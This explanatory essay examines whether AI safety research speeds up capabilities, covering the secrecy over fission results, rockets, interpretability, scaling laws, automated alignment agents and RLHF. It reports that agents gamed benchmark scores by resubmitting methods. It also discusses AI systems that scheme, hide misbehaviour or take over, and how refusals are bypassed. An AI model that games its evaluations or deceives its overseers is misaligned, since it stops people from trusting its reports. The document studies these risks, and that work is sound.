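The French group had also seen an American press release wrongly reporting that the Washington group had announced the same result weeks earlier. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and the Columbia group published its papers too. The true figure is about 2.5, but the French estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Some of them wrote to the authorities in Britain and Germany, and official research programmes followed.

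Weart thinks the scheme nearly succeeded. Only the groups in Paris and New York were doing this experiment, so an agreement between them might have kept the number unpublished for a while. But both groups had found the neutrons independently within weeks of each other, and newspapers were already writing about atomic explosions. Secrecy in 1939 might have delayed other countries by only a few months.

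Secrecy achieved more in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, a value that determined whether carbon could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to. German scientists later measured the value themselves and got it wrong. They abandoned carbon for a rare form of hydrogen and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American value might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

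Withholding a result does much more good when rivals are not about to find it themselves. In this case, they looked for it and reached the wrong answer, but Szilard couldn't have known in advance that they would. He had to ask for secrecy about several results, annoying his colleagues each time, to keep secret one that mattered a great deal.

That June, two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards a new element that could be used in a bomb, because they hadn't seen the connection between their work and fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already proposing to journal editors that a committee of physicists review papers on fission. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement. When physicists at the University of California discovered plutonium that December,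 they submitted letters to a journal, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to a book review in Inference (2021).

The fall of France did a lot to change people's minds. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Szilard and Breit had thought about how secrecy would hurt the people they were asking to accept it. Breit expected the committee to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, and Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who were not yet well known.

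Szilard's plan had some features of a roadmap. He reasoned backward from a bomb to the measurements that would make one possible, and he stated the condition under which journals could print the results. But the plan covered only publication, and the physicists carried on with the research. Their secrecy probably helped keep the bomb from Germany, but the United States built atomic bombs and dropped them on two Japanese cities. Whether the plan succeeded depends on whether the danger was a German bomb or any bomb.

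### Rockets and the interpretability analogy

In the 1930s Wernher von Braun and other German engineers wanted to make spaceflight possible, and the army paid for their rockets. Their work led to the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which Germany fired at London and Antwerp. Military rockets later helped spaceflight in turn. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile, and the United States sent its first astronauts into orbit on converted missiles.

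Unlike the dangers of the mousepox and tabun research, the military use of rockets surprised no one, since a rocket that can carry a capsule can also carry a warhead. The sponsor funded the work for that military use, and some of the engineers accepted this so they could work on space travel.

The 2024 forum post *a rocket interpretability analogy* compares the space race with interpretability research. The post says that the space race received 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, and that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists could work on this technology enthusiastically because they had an inspiring story about exploration. Similarly, interpretability researchers may believe they are helping to save the world while AI companies use the researchers' tools to find inefficiencies in models and build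 better products.

The budget figure is about right for NASA in 1966, but it covers the whole agency. According to a reply to the post, launch vehicles took less than half of the budget for Apollo, the Moon landing programme, and spacecraft, which were of little use for nuclear missiles, took a similar amount. If NASA had divided its whole budget the same way, rockets would have received at most about 2.2% of the federal budget. Even this would greatly overstate the contribution to missiles, because NASA tended to modify military rockets. The United States had working intercontinental missiles before President Kennedy announced the Moon landing goal in 1961. The reply suggests that NASA mainly helped the missile programme indirectly, for example by giving contractors steadier work and sharing their overheads.

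In another reply to *a rocket interpretability analogy*, Jackson Wagner argues that NASA's work had military value beyond rockets. Some military uses of satellites became very important, and others came to nothing. Equipment for keeping astronauts alive, such as spacesuits, turned out to be of little use to the military, though Wagner thinks even this would not have been clear at the time. A planner in 1961 could have said that rockets were riskier than spacesuits, but would have found it much harder to rank the uses of satellites by risk.

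In the discussion, the post's author accepted that most of NASA's work probably had no direct military use, but guessed that the agency would have received far less money without the overlap with military work. Someone else thought the main motive for funding it was to convince neutral countries that the American system was superior. Either motive could explain the size of the budget, so we can't use it to decide between them.

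The comparison with Apollo works better as an argument about funding than about harm. It is plausible that sponsors favour research with a second use, and that researchers don't always notice why their field is well funded. But Apollo is a weak example of civilian research creating a weapon, because the weapon already existed. Interpretability would meaningfully speed up dangerous AI only if it gave developers something they don't have and would not soon find by other means.

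People who replied to the post disagreed about whether interpretability research had already advanced capabilities. One doubted that it had made any major counterfactual contribution, and thought it was popular because it offers well-defined projects and quick feedback. Another was willing to bet that it had, because the work of Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning. Neither had measured the effect. In a later review, the post's author stood by the claim that interpretability has strong potential to boost capabilities, which is easier to defend than the claim that it already has.

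### What the cases cannot show

These five cases are well known because something dangerous came out of them, or nearly did. They prove that research with a harmless aim can lead to a weapon, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because nobody has a list of all the insecticide projects or virus experiments that hurt no one.

Some near misses are probably missing from the record too. Lewis and colleagues mention stories that circulated after the mousepox paper about researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. If these stories are true, the published cases understate how often such surprises occur. Successful precautions are also easy to miss. If biologists decide not to build mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, they won't see whether it would have caused a disaster.

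False alarms are also easy to forget, which makes foresight look better than it was. In 1935 Szilard asked for secrecy over chain reactions that could not have worked, four years before the similar request that now seems remarkably wise. In 2013 researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, because no antitoxin was available. Lewis and colleagues report that other laboratories later received samples and contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. By then the secrecy had severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment.

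The same problem affects the warning in the mousepox proposal. It looks important now because the mice died. Suppose 200 proposals to the same committees had contained a similar warning about an unlikely outcome, and only one had produced a dangerous result. A rule that stopped all of them would have prevented one danger and blocked 199 other projects. The rule might still be worth having if the danger were great enough, but we can't tell from the mousepox case alone whether there were 200 such proposals or 2.

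As with grants, taking all the proposals that a committee approved and counting how many led to dangerous results would give a better estimate. This would require deciding in advance what makes a result dangerous, and biologists have had trouble agreeing on that. More than a decade after the mousepox paper, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the "dual use" label had failed to clearly identify which research might need extra scrutiny.

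## By what routes can AI safety research speed up AI capabilities?

AI safety research rarely produces a danger as directly as Gerhard Schrader did in 1936, when he accidentally made a nerve poison. Other people usually have to act on its results before a dangerous capability arrives sooner. Safety researchers might learn something that helps designers build better models, publish measurements that attract investment, found companies that compete with existing ones, or fix weaknesses that also hold back ordinary AI research. Their work can also encourage developers to deploy riskier systems, and it gives whoever holds a model more control over what the model does.

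### Understanding how models work

If interpretability researchers find the mechanism behind a skill, a designer can check whether a kind of network that needs less compute has the same mechanism, and add it if not. This is roughly what happened with two experimental designs, H3 and Hyena.

Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each word with the words before it. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, so designers have looked for alternatives that need less computation. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described parts of transformers they called induction heads. When a word comes up for the second time, an induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that again. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches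 "Ada", the head raises the probability of "Lovelace".

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, 2022) turned this behaviour into a test for state space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every pair of words. Fu and colleagues trained these models on artificial sequences in which the right answer was whatever had followed a particular symbol earlier on. Existing state space models did badly because they had trouble recalling earlier items and comparing them with later ones. So the team designed H3, a layer with one component that remembers the latest items, another that holds information for much longer, and multiplications that let the model compare the two. H3 solved the artificial tasks and came close to a transformer at predicting ordinary text. A small hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than the transformer.

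In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Michael Poli and colleagues used harder versions of the same tests to choose between designs for Hyena. At a few hundred million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer while using about 20% less computation in training.

The H3 and Hyena papers therefore borrowed a diagnosis and a test from interpretability. The same architectures might have been developed without either, since Alex Graves and colleagues at DeepMind had tested neural networks on a similar recall task in 2014, long before anyone described induction heads.

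Albert Gu and Tri Dao built on H3's layer for a 2023 design called Mamba, and some openly released models, such as AI21's Jamba and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, combine Mamba-type layers with attention. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't rule out that one of them uses something similar. Hyena's 20% saving in training computation is equivalent to having 25% more computation. A developer that quadruples its computation every year gets an extra 25% in about two months anyway, so the saving would speed it up by roughly that much. The speedup could be longer because Hyena saves more on very long texts, but it would be zero if someone else was about to find an equally good design.

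Nate Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, gives a more general reason to worry about interpretability. He expects that a detailed look inside today's models would show a mess of coincidences and hacks. Researchers would have to understand and untangle this mess to aim an AI system reliably at a goal. But the mess also makes the system inefficient and error-prone, so untangling it would make the system more capable too. Soares guesses that the first big gains in capabilities would come before the first big gains in alignment, because it is easier to notice that a design is inefficient than to work out what goal it is pursuing. People trying to align AI would then always be catching up, since someone nearby could use each new insight to build a stronger system.

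Understanding plausibly helps with both goals, but the argument is alarming because of its claim about order, which Soares offers as a guess. The two goals may also need different kinds of understanding. Rewriting a network to run faster requires knowing its workings in detail, whereas getting it to behave well in new situations might require only broader knowledge of how training shapes behaviour.

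A reply to Soares's post suggests that capabilities sometimes have to come first. The Wright brothers spent years improving their gliders, and once they had one that flew well enough to practise on, they quickly solved the problem of steering. This is a good point about how engineers learn, but the Wrights could crash a glider and build another, whereas Soares thinks a theory of how to aim a very powerful AI system has to work on the first real attempt.

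Charbel-Raphaël once shared this worry about interpretability but has mostly given it up. His *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) warned that interpretability could be harmful overall, partly because it would help capabilities. In a later review of his claims, he put the chance that useful interpretability results would be too dangerous to publish at under 10%. He was unsure whether interpretability already helps capabilities, and put the chance between 30% and 70%. He knew of a new architecture that used an interpretability discovery, but doubted that it would make a notable difference compared with training larger models on more data. He also thought it was easier to remove capabilities with interpretability than to add them.

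Charbel-Raphaël retracted only some of his claims. He still wouldn't be very surprised if interpretability led to a completely new kind of AI that learned from much less data, which would matter far more than a 20% saving. He also still couldn't name an interpretability technique that beat more ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model. So by the time of his review, interpretability had produced neither large capability gains nor large safety gains, and Soares's prediction about which would come first was still untested.

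### Measuring progress and risk

People who worry about powerful AI want to know when it will arrive, so some of them have studied how performance improves as models grow. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known results in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. When data and computation are plentiful, the relation between the error L and the number of parameters N is roughly

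L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N₀ is a constant. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces the error by about 16%, and multiplying it by ten again reduces what remains by another 16%.

Scaling laws help people forecast when AI might become dangerous, but they also give a company a reason to pay for a much larger model, because it can estimate the improvement before it spends the money. Several of Anthropic's founders worked on the scaling laws. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says that this group went on to lead the training of GPT-3, and that the scaling results were part of the justification. This is unusually direct evidence, because the researchers themselves acknowledge how they used their results.

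It is less clear that the scaling laws made larger models arrive much sooner. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had already reported in 2017 that error falls predictably with more data across several kinds of task. OpenAI's 2020 version was also partly wrong. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers who followed it were building models too large for the amount of data they used. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on about four times as much data, beat one with 280 billion that used the same amount of computation. So the 2020 scaling laws probably encouraged developers to spend more but also led them to waste some of the money.

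Tests can also speed up capabilities by giving developers a target. Dan Hendrycks, who later wrote about capability externalities, was the lead author of MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects. For several years, companies advertised new models by their MMLU scores. MMLU measured knowledge, but a test of a dangerous ability could become a target in the same way. If safety researchers publish a good test of whether a model can carry out AI research on its own, a company that wants an automated researcher can train its models until they pass.

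Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, show how quickly AI agents can now improve test scores. They gave agents sets of public benchmarks for ten failures, such as deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and asked them to find training methods that raised the scores. The agents succeeded on all ten. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Higher scores here meant better-behaved models, but agents that can do this could probably also find training methods that raise a model's scores on tests of hacking or AI research.

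Two things limit the damage. First, companies that want a model to be better at hacking or research already have commercial tests to train it on, so a safety test may add little. Second, Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests of the same failure. A developer who trained a model against a single published test of a dangerous ability might likewise improve its performance on that test but not much else.

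### Companies founded out of concern for safety

Some safety researchers believe they have to work with the most capable models, because the worst problems may not appear in weaker ones. Outsiders have limited access to such models, which gives these researchers a reason to join or start a company that builds them. The company then has to sell products to raise the enormous amounts of money it needs for computers. Its competitors respond by releasing better products sooner.

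OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to make advanced AI benefit everyone. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, with a stronger emphasis on safety. Anthropic's *Core Views* says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. Anthropic held Claude back to avoid adding to the race, until the gap between it and the best publicly available models had shrunk. The company now sells some of the most capable models in the world.

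In return, safety research gets access to unfinished models. Chen and colleagues used the public benchmarks and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. An outside group could hardly have done this experiment, because companies don't usually share unfinished versions of their best models.

How much Anthropic has sped up AI depends on what its founders and staff would have done otherwise. Many of them were already building large models at OpenAI and might have stayed there, which suggests a small effect. But a new company can also speed up its rivals by threatening to take their customers and by showing investors that there is room for another competitor, which suggests a large effect. We can't observe what would have happened without Anthropic to check which is right.

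The same difficulty applies to courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. Charbel-Raphaël admits that he schedules interpretability early in his seminars because students find it more engaging than carefully prepared sessions on risk. Some students drawn in by interpretability may end up doing safety work they would never have considered, while others may find that they like working on neural networks and take a job making them more capable. Researchers could follow former students and count how many do each, but the count would include some who would have gone into AI without the course.

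### Weaknesses that hold back both kinds of research

Current AI systems are bad at some things that alignment research needs. They reason poorly about messy conceptual questions, and they are unreliable when nobody can check an answer. In 2026, people who work on AI safety disagreed about whether to improve these skills deliberately.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue for improving AI systems' judgement about strategy and philosophy early. They consider a developer that is running out of time and will have to hand over safety research, and eventually most major decisions about AI risk, to AI systems. They want it to hand over to the weakest system that can do the job, because a more capable one might be more likely to scheme, which means pretending to be on people's side while working against them. But if the weaker system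 has poor judgement in these areas, the developer has to wait for a stronger one. Improving that judgement early would let the handover happen sooner, relative to when the most dangerous capabilities arrive.

Greenblatt and Stastny admit that "some general acceleration might be unavoidable", so they prefer to improve narrow skills. They don't recommend work on making AI more useful in general, except perhaps very late, because it would clearly speed up AI progress. They also expect ordinary commercial incentives to solve many of the difficulties, including some of the hardest. If so, safety research on these difficulties will do less harm and less good, because companies would have solved them anyway.

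They also raise a serious problem for their own proposal. People may not be able to rely on a system safely until it can learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. But a system that learns this well could also train on far more experience than anyone gets in a lifetime, and might quickly become far better than people at most things. In that case the developer couldn't reach the safe handover before the dangerous capability, because the same skill would produce both.

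Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* proposes improving AI systems' strategic judgement. A system with good strategic judgement might realise that AI isn't yet good enough at alignment or philosophy to build its own successors safely, and then persuade people to pause or help them arrange a pause. Dai warns that better strategy could instead help a misaligned system take over.

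*Anti-Slop Interventions?* suggests that alignment and capabilities researchers may want the same thing. It considers the possibility that disaster is most likely to come from AI "slop", meaning work that looks good but isn't, rather than from AI systems that scheme. If so, making AI systems better at telling good work from bad would help prevent a disaster and also make them more useful for everything else.

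Critics of these proposals point out that techniques for improving one skill often work on others. A few years ago, researchers noticed that language models gave better answers when told to think step by step. The trick worked on many kinds of problem and contributed to the reasoning models companies now sell, though it had looked harmless. Training on logic puzzles has also improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics. A method for teaching models philosophy that helped with nothing else would be quite unusual, and even then a company could copy the method and use it to teach something else.

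According to one critical forum post, some supporters also think that progress on these skills is easy because companies have neglected them. Yet when asked about side effects, they say that companies have already found all the easy improvements, so a few safety researchers can't speed anything up. These beliefs are consistent only if the skills matter a lot for alignment and hardly at all for other AI research. The critic also thinks that lack of trust may hold back a handover more than lack of skill. An AI system that is excellent at alignment research is of little use if people can't tell whether it is doing the research honestly.

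The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence about how much special skill alignment research needs. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score, then started again using what it had learned. A separate program rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

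Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than when they chose their own direction. An agent also cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

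So for failures people can already measure, a general-purpose agent seems good enough, and there is less reason to risk improving its philosophical judgement first. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 improved the early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. This supports Greenblatt and Stastny's hope that weaker systems can help align stronger ones, though only for the ten failures the test covered.

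The experiment is less reassuring about the speed-up, because very little in the agents' procedure is specific to alignment. Someone could ask the same agents to raise scores on coding or mathematics tests instead of safety benchmarks. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, but they worry that automated alignment research may progress more slowly than automated capabilities research. The hardest failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so each experiment could take much longer than 30 minutes.

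*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern, that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. A model that hides its misbehaviour can appear to have improved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that automated research could contain serious mistakes that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident that their next model was safe when it wasn't. Capabilities researchers are less likely to have this problem, because it is easy to notice when a program doesn't run.

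If automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, a dangerous system could arrive before researchers know how to make it safe. Suppose that without automation, researchers would need four years to solve some safety problem and five years to build the system that makes it urgent. If automation makes safety research one and a half times as fast and capabilities research twice as fast, the solution will take about two years and eight months, and the system two years and six months. The solution would then come two months after the system instead of a year before it.

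Automation could also favour safety. Greenblatt and Stastny expect that extra thinking, as opposed to extra computer time for experiments, helps safety research more than capabilities research. Automated researchers would supply much more thinking, while the number of chips would grow more slowly. If Greenblatt and Stastny are right, safety research would gain more from automation, and the multipliers in the example should be reversed.

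### Safer systems and bigger risks

If safety research makes AI systems more reliable, companies may feel comfortable releasing more capable ones. Philip Trammell makes this argument in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) and mentions RLHF as a possible example. Economists use the term "risk compensation" when people respond to greater safety by taking more risks. In 1975, for example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, so that safety rules had saved few lives, if any.

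A very simple model of a developer shows how this could happen. Let x be how capable a system the developer deploys, and let s be how good its safety methods are. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is x/s, so that it rises with capability and falls with better safety. The developer gains x if all goes well and nothing if there is a catastrophe. Its expected gain is

x(1 − x/s)

which is greatest when x = s/2. The probability of a catastrophe is then one half, however good the safety methods are. If safety researchers double s, the developer deploys a system that is twice as capable, and the risk stays where it was.

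One half is absurdly high, but it is easy to make the model more realistic by giving the developer something to lose. If it already has a business worth w, which a catastrophe would destroy, its expected gain becomes

(w + x)(1 − x/s)

and the best choice is x = (s − w)/2, as long as s is greater than w. With w = 1 and s = 2, the developer chooses x = 0.5, and the risk is 25%. If safety research doubles s to 4, the developer chooses x = 1.5, and the risk rises to 37.5%. Better safety has made a catastrophe more likely. The developer is still happy with this trade, because it now stands to gain much more. People who share the risk and don't share the profits have lost out.

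But suppose the developer has only enough chips for x = 0.5. Doubling s then halves the risk, from 25% to 12.5%. In this model, safety research has its full effect on the risk when the developer is limited by something other than fear of a catastrophe, such as chips, money or the state of the technology. It helps much less, or even does harm, when fear is the only limit.

It is hard to say which of these is closer to the truth, because we don't know what developers would have done without safeguards. In 2025, some developers added safeguards against biological and chemical weapons to their new models. If they would otherwise have withheld the models, the safeguards made the release possible. But they were under heavy pressure from competitors and might have released the models anyway, in which case the safeguards reduced the risk.

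The evidence from driving is mixed too. A 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives, and found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove less carefully. A developer may think harder about such trade-offs than most drivers do, but it may care more about releasing a product first than about the exact level of risk.

The model also assumes that the developer knows how good its safety methods are. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) says alignment methods might work well enough to give people a false impression of safety and make them less cautious. In the example with w = 1, suppose the developer believes s is 4 when it is really 2. It deploys x = 1.5, expecting a risk of 37.5%, but the actual risk is 75%. A safety method that looks better than it is can therefore be worse than no new method,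 which makes the undetected errors that Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe more worrying.

### Control for whoever holds the model

Most alignment methods work regardless of who uses them. A dictator can't do much with a powerful system that doesn't follow his instructions or behaves unpredictably, so better control can make a system's existing abilities dangerous, even without making the system more capable.

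Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this a trade-off between misalignment and misuse. They think a future AI system far more capable than people might take control if its goals differed from ours, but if its goals matched those of a small group, that group could use it to take control. Training that makes a model more helpful and honest also makes it more useful to any users who want to do harm. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around this, and anyone with enough access to a model can remove the refusals with a little further training.

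In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) are concerned with censorship and manipulation, where there is already some evidence of misuse. The same methods that teach a model to refuse to explain how to make a bomb can teach it to refuse to discuss a massacre. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their chatbots must decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

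Governments were censoring books, newspapers and search engines long before alignment research existed, so the research isn't to blame for censorship itself. Without alignment methods, a company under orders could still delete material from the training data or block certain words, and Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese companies also filter their data for forbidden keywords. Alignment methods probably make censorship easier to carry out and harder to notice, because the model can discuss most of a topic normally while avoiding one part of it. Ball and Hackemann also note that users can often get around this kind of training. But safety researchers are working to make refusals harder to bypass, and if they succeed, politically motivated refusals will be harder to bypass too.

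Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop. Ball and Hackemann want users to have a choice of competing models and outsiders to have better ways to check what a developer has trained a model to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some kinds of alignment could, in principle, reduce the risk of an AI takeover without making misuse more likely. For example, if a system served everyone whose interests matter, there would be nobody outside the group for it to harm. But whoever trains that system could use the same methods to change its goals later.

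## Did training on human feedback do more for capabilities than for safety?

RLHF is the safety method that people most often blame for speeding up AI, largely because OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, defended it in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He posted his defense on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that RLHF had sped up AI much more than Christiano thought.

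### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts with a model that can already give passable answers. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one or ranks them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons instead of scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently.

Nobody could afford to pay people to judge every answer a model writes during training, so a reward model trained on their choices stands in for them. It gives each answer a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

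P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with a bigger gap meaning a more likely win. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. Answer A explains how air scatters light and scores 2, while answer B goes off topic and scores 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(1) is about 2.7, the reward model predicts that 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7), or about 73%, of people would choose A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

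The reward model learns by comparing such predictions with what people chose. Its error is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the error is 0.31, and the training algorithm widens the gap a little. If the person picks B, the error is 1.31, and the algorithm narrows the gap by more.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

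total reward = r − β log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

Here β sets how strict the penalty is. If A and B were the only possible answers and equally likely before training, the ideal model would give answer A 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% of the time with β = 0.5, and always with no penalty.

The penalty is there because the reward model only imitates people's judgement and can be badly wrong about unusual text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested this by training models increasingly hard against the same reward model. The summaries got better at first and then worse, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

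### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots. They taught a one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour. Other researchers had trained systems on people's preferences since at least 2011, but on much simpler tasks. The main advance was making the method affordable for deep learning. For an Atari game, computing cost about $25 and human labour about $36 at the US minimum wage.

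The researchers hoped to address the worry that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from people's values. They also called the work a step towards practical applications. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls wanting to move on to harder problems, such as how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily judge. He writes that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong afterwards.

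In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research direction for extending the approach. They wanted AI that could help with tasks from answering emails to software engineering and running a business. They also wanted aligned systems to be "economical", meaning no more expensive and no less capable than other systems, so that developers would have no reason to build unaligned ones. Commercial usefulness was therefore part of the safety strategy. They stressed that success was not guaranteed and that readers shouldn't treat the research direction as a plan for achieving alignment.

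Christiano had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, but OpenAI's team didn't complete one until 2019. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. It described learning from human judgements of language as a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe" for real-world tasks. The team used 5,000 comparisons to teach the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and 60,000 to teach it to summarise, though it mostly copied whole sentences from the original. Raters liked this, perhaps because copied sentences are rarely wrong and easy to check.

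Stiennon and colleagues got much better summaries a year later, with larger models and closer supervision of the raters. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to summaries written by people 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The team said they were partly motivated by the fear that more powerful systems would make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. They also listed dialogue as a possible use of the method.

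OpenAI then applied RLHF to the requests its customers were sending. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues describe how about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The researchers wanted the resulting models, called InstructGPT, to be helpful, honest and harmless, and they wanted to test an alignment method on real users instead of toy problems. They also considered the experience valuable for later systems, because several proposals for controlling superhuman AI rely on RLHF.

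The commercial value was obvious to outsiders. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a personal post written soon after the paper came out, predicted that even "purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", since a model trained on human feedback could do as well as one with a hundred times as many parameters.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview" to find out how people used it and where it failed. OpenAI had fine-tuned a model from the newer GPT-3.5 series in much the same way as InstructGPT, but added conversations in which human trainers wrote both sides. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

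### What RLHF improved

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline, because it often failed to do what people asked. Ouyang and colleagues also compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 trained further only on the contractors' example answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. In the preference formula, this is a gap of about one point, the same as between the two answers about the sky.

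Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for requests from OpenAI's customers, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

However, the basic version of RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original pretraining. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives results for a stronger model, which averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0% after it. So RLHF greatly increased what people could get these models to do while adding very little to what the models knew.

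InstructGPT's safety gains were real but uneven:

- On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.
- When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that request it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked to be toxic it was much more so.
- It showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

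Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation might be that it usually did what users asked, even if this could cause harm. They had told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing the training data. Developers have since used RLHF to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, so InstructGPT's compliance was partly a result of what its developers chose to reward.

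These tests measured everyday safety in a model too weak to cause a catastrophe. The case for RLHF as protection against catastrophe depends much more on what researchers could later build on it.

### The argument of January 2023

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, because he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought RLHF hardly mattered to AI companies' profits yet.

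Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised fine-tuning, training it to imitate good conversations. He attributed its success to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and to how few people had noticed how good language models had become. Even before any RLHF, GPT-3.5 was considerably more capable than GPT-3. Habryka replied that without RLHF it would have been much harder to write enough good examples, and harder to stop the chatbot from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

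The best comparison available was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained the older one with supervised fine-tuning and the newer one with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen tests that suggested a real but modest difference. But the older model had learned to imitate outputs that people rated highly, so it had also benefited from human feedback. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of reinforcement learning than about the value of people's ratings.

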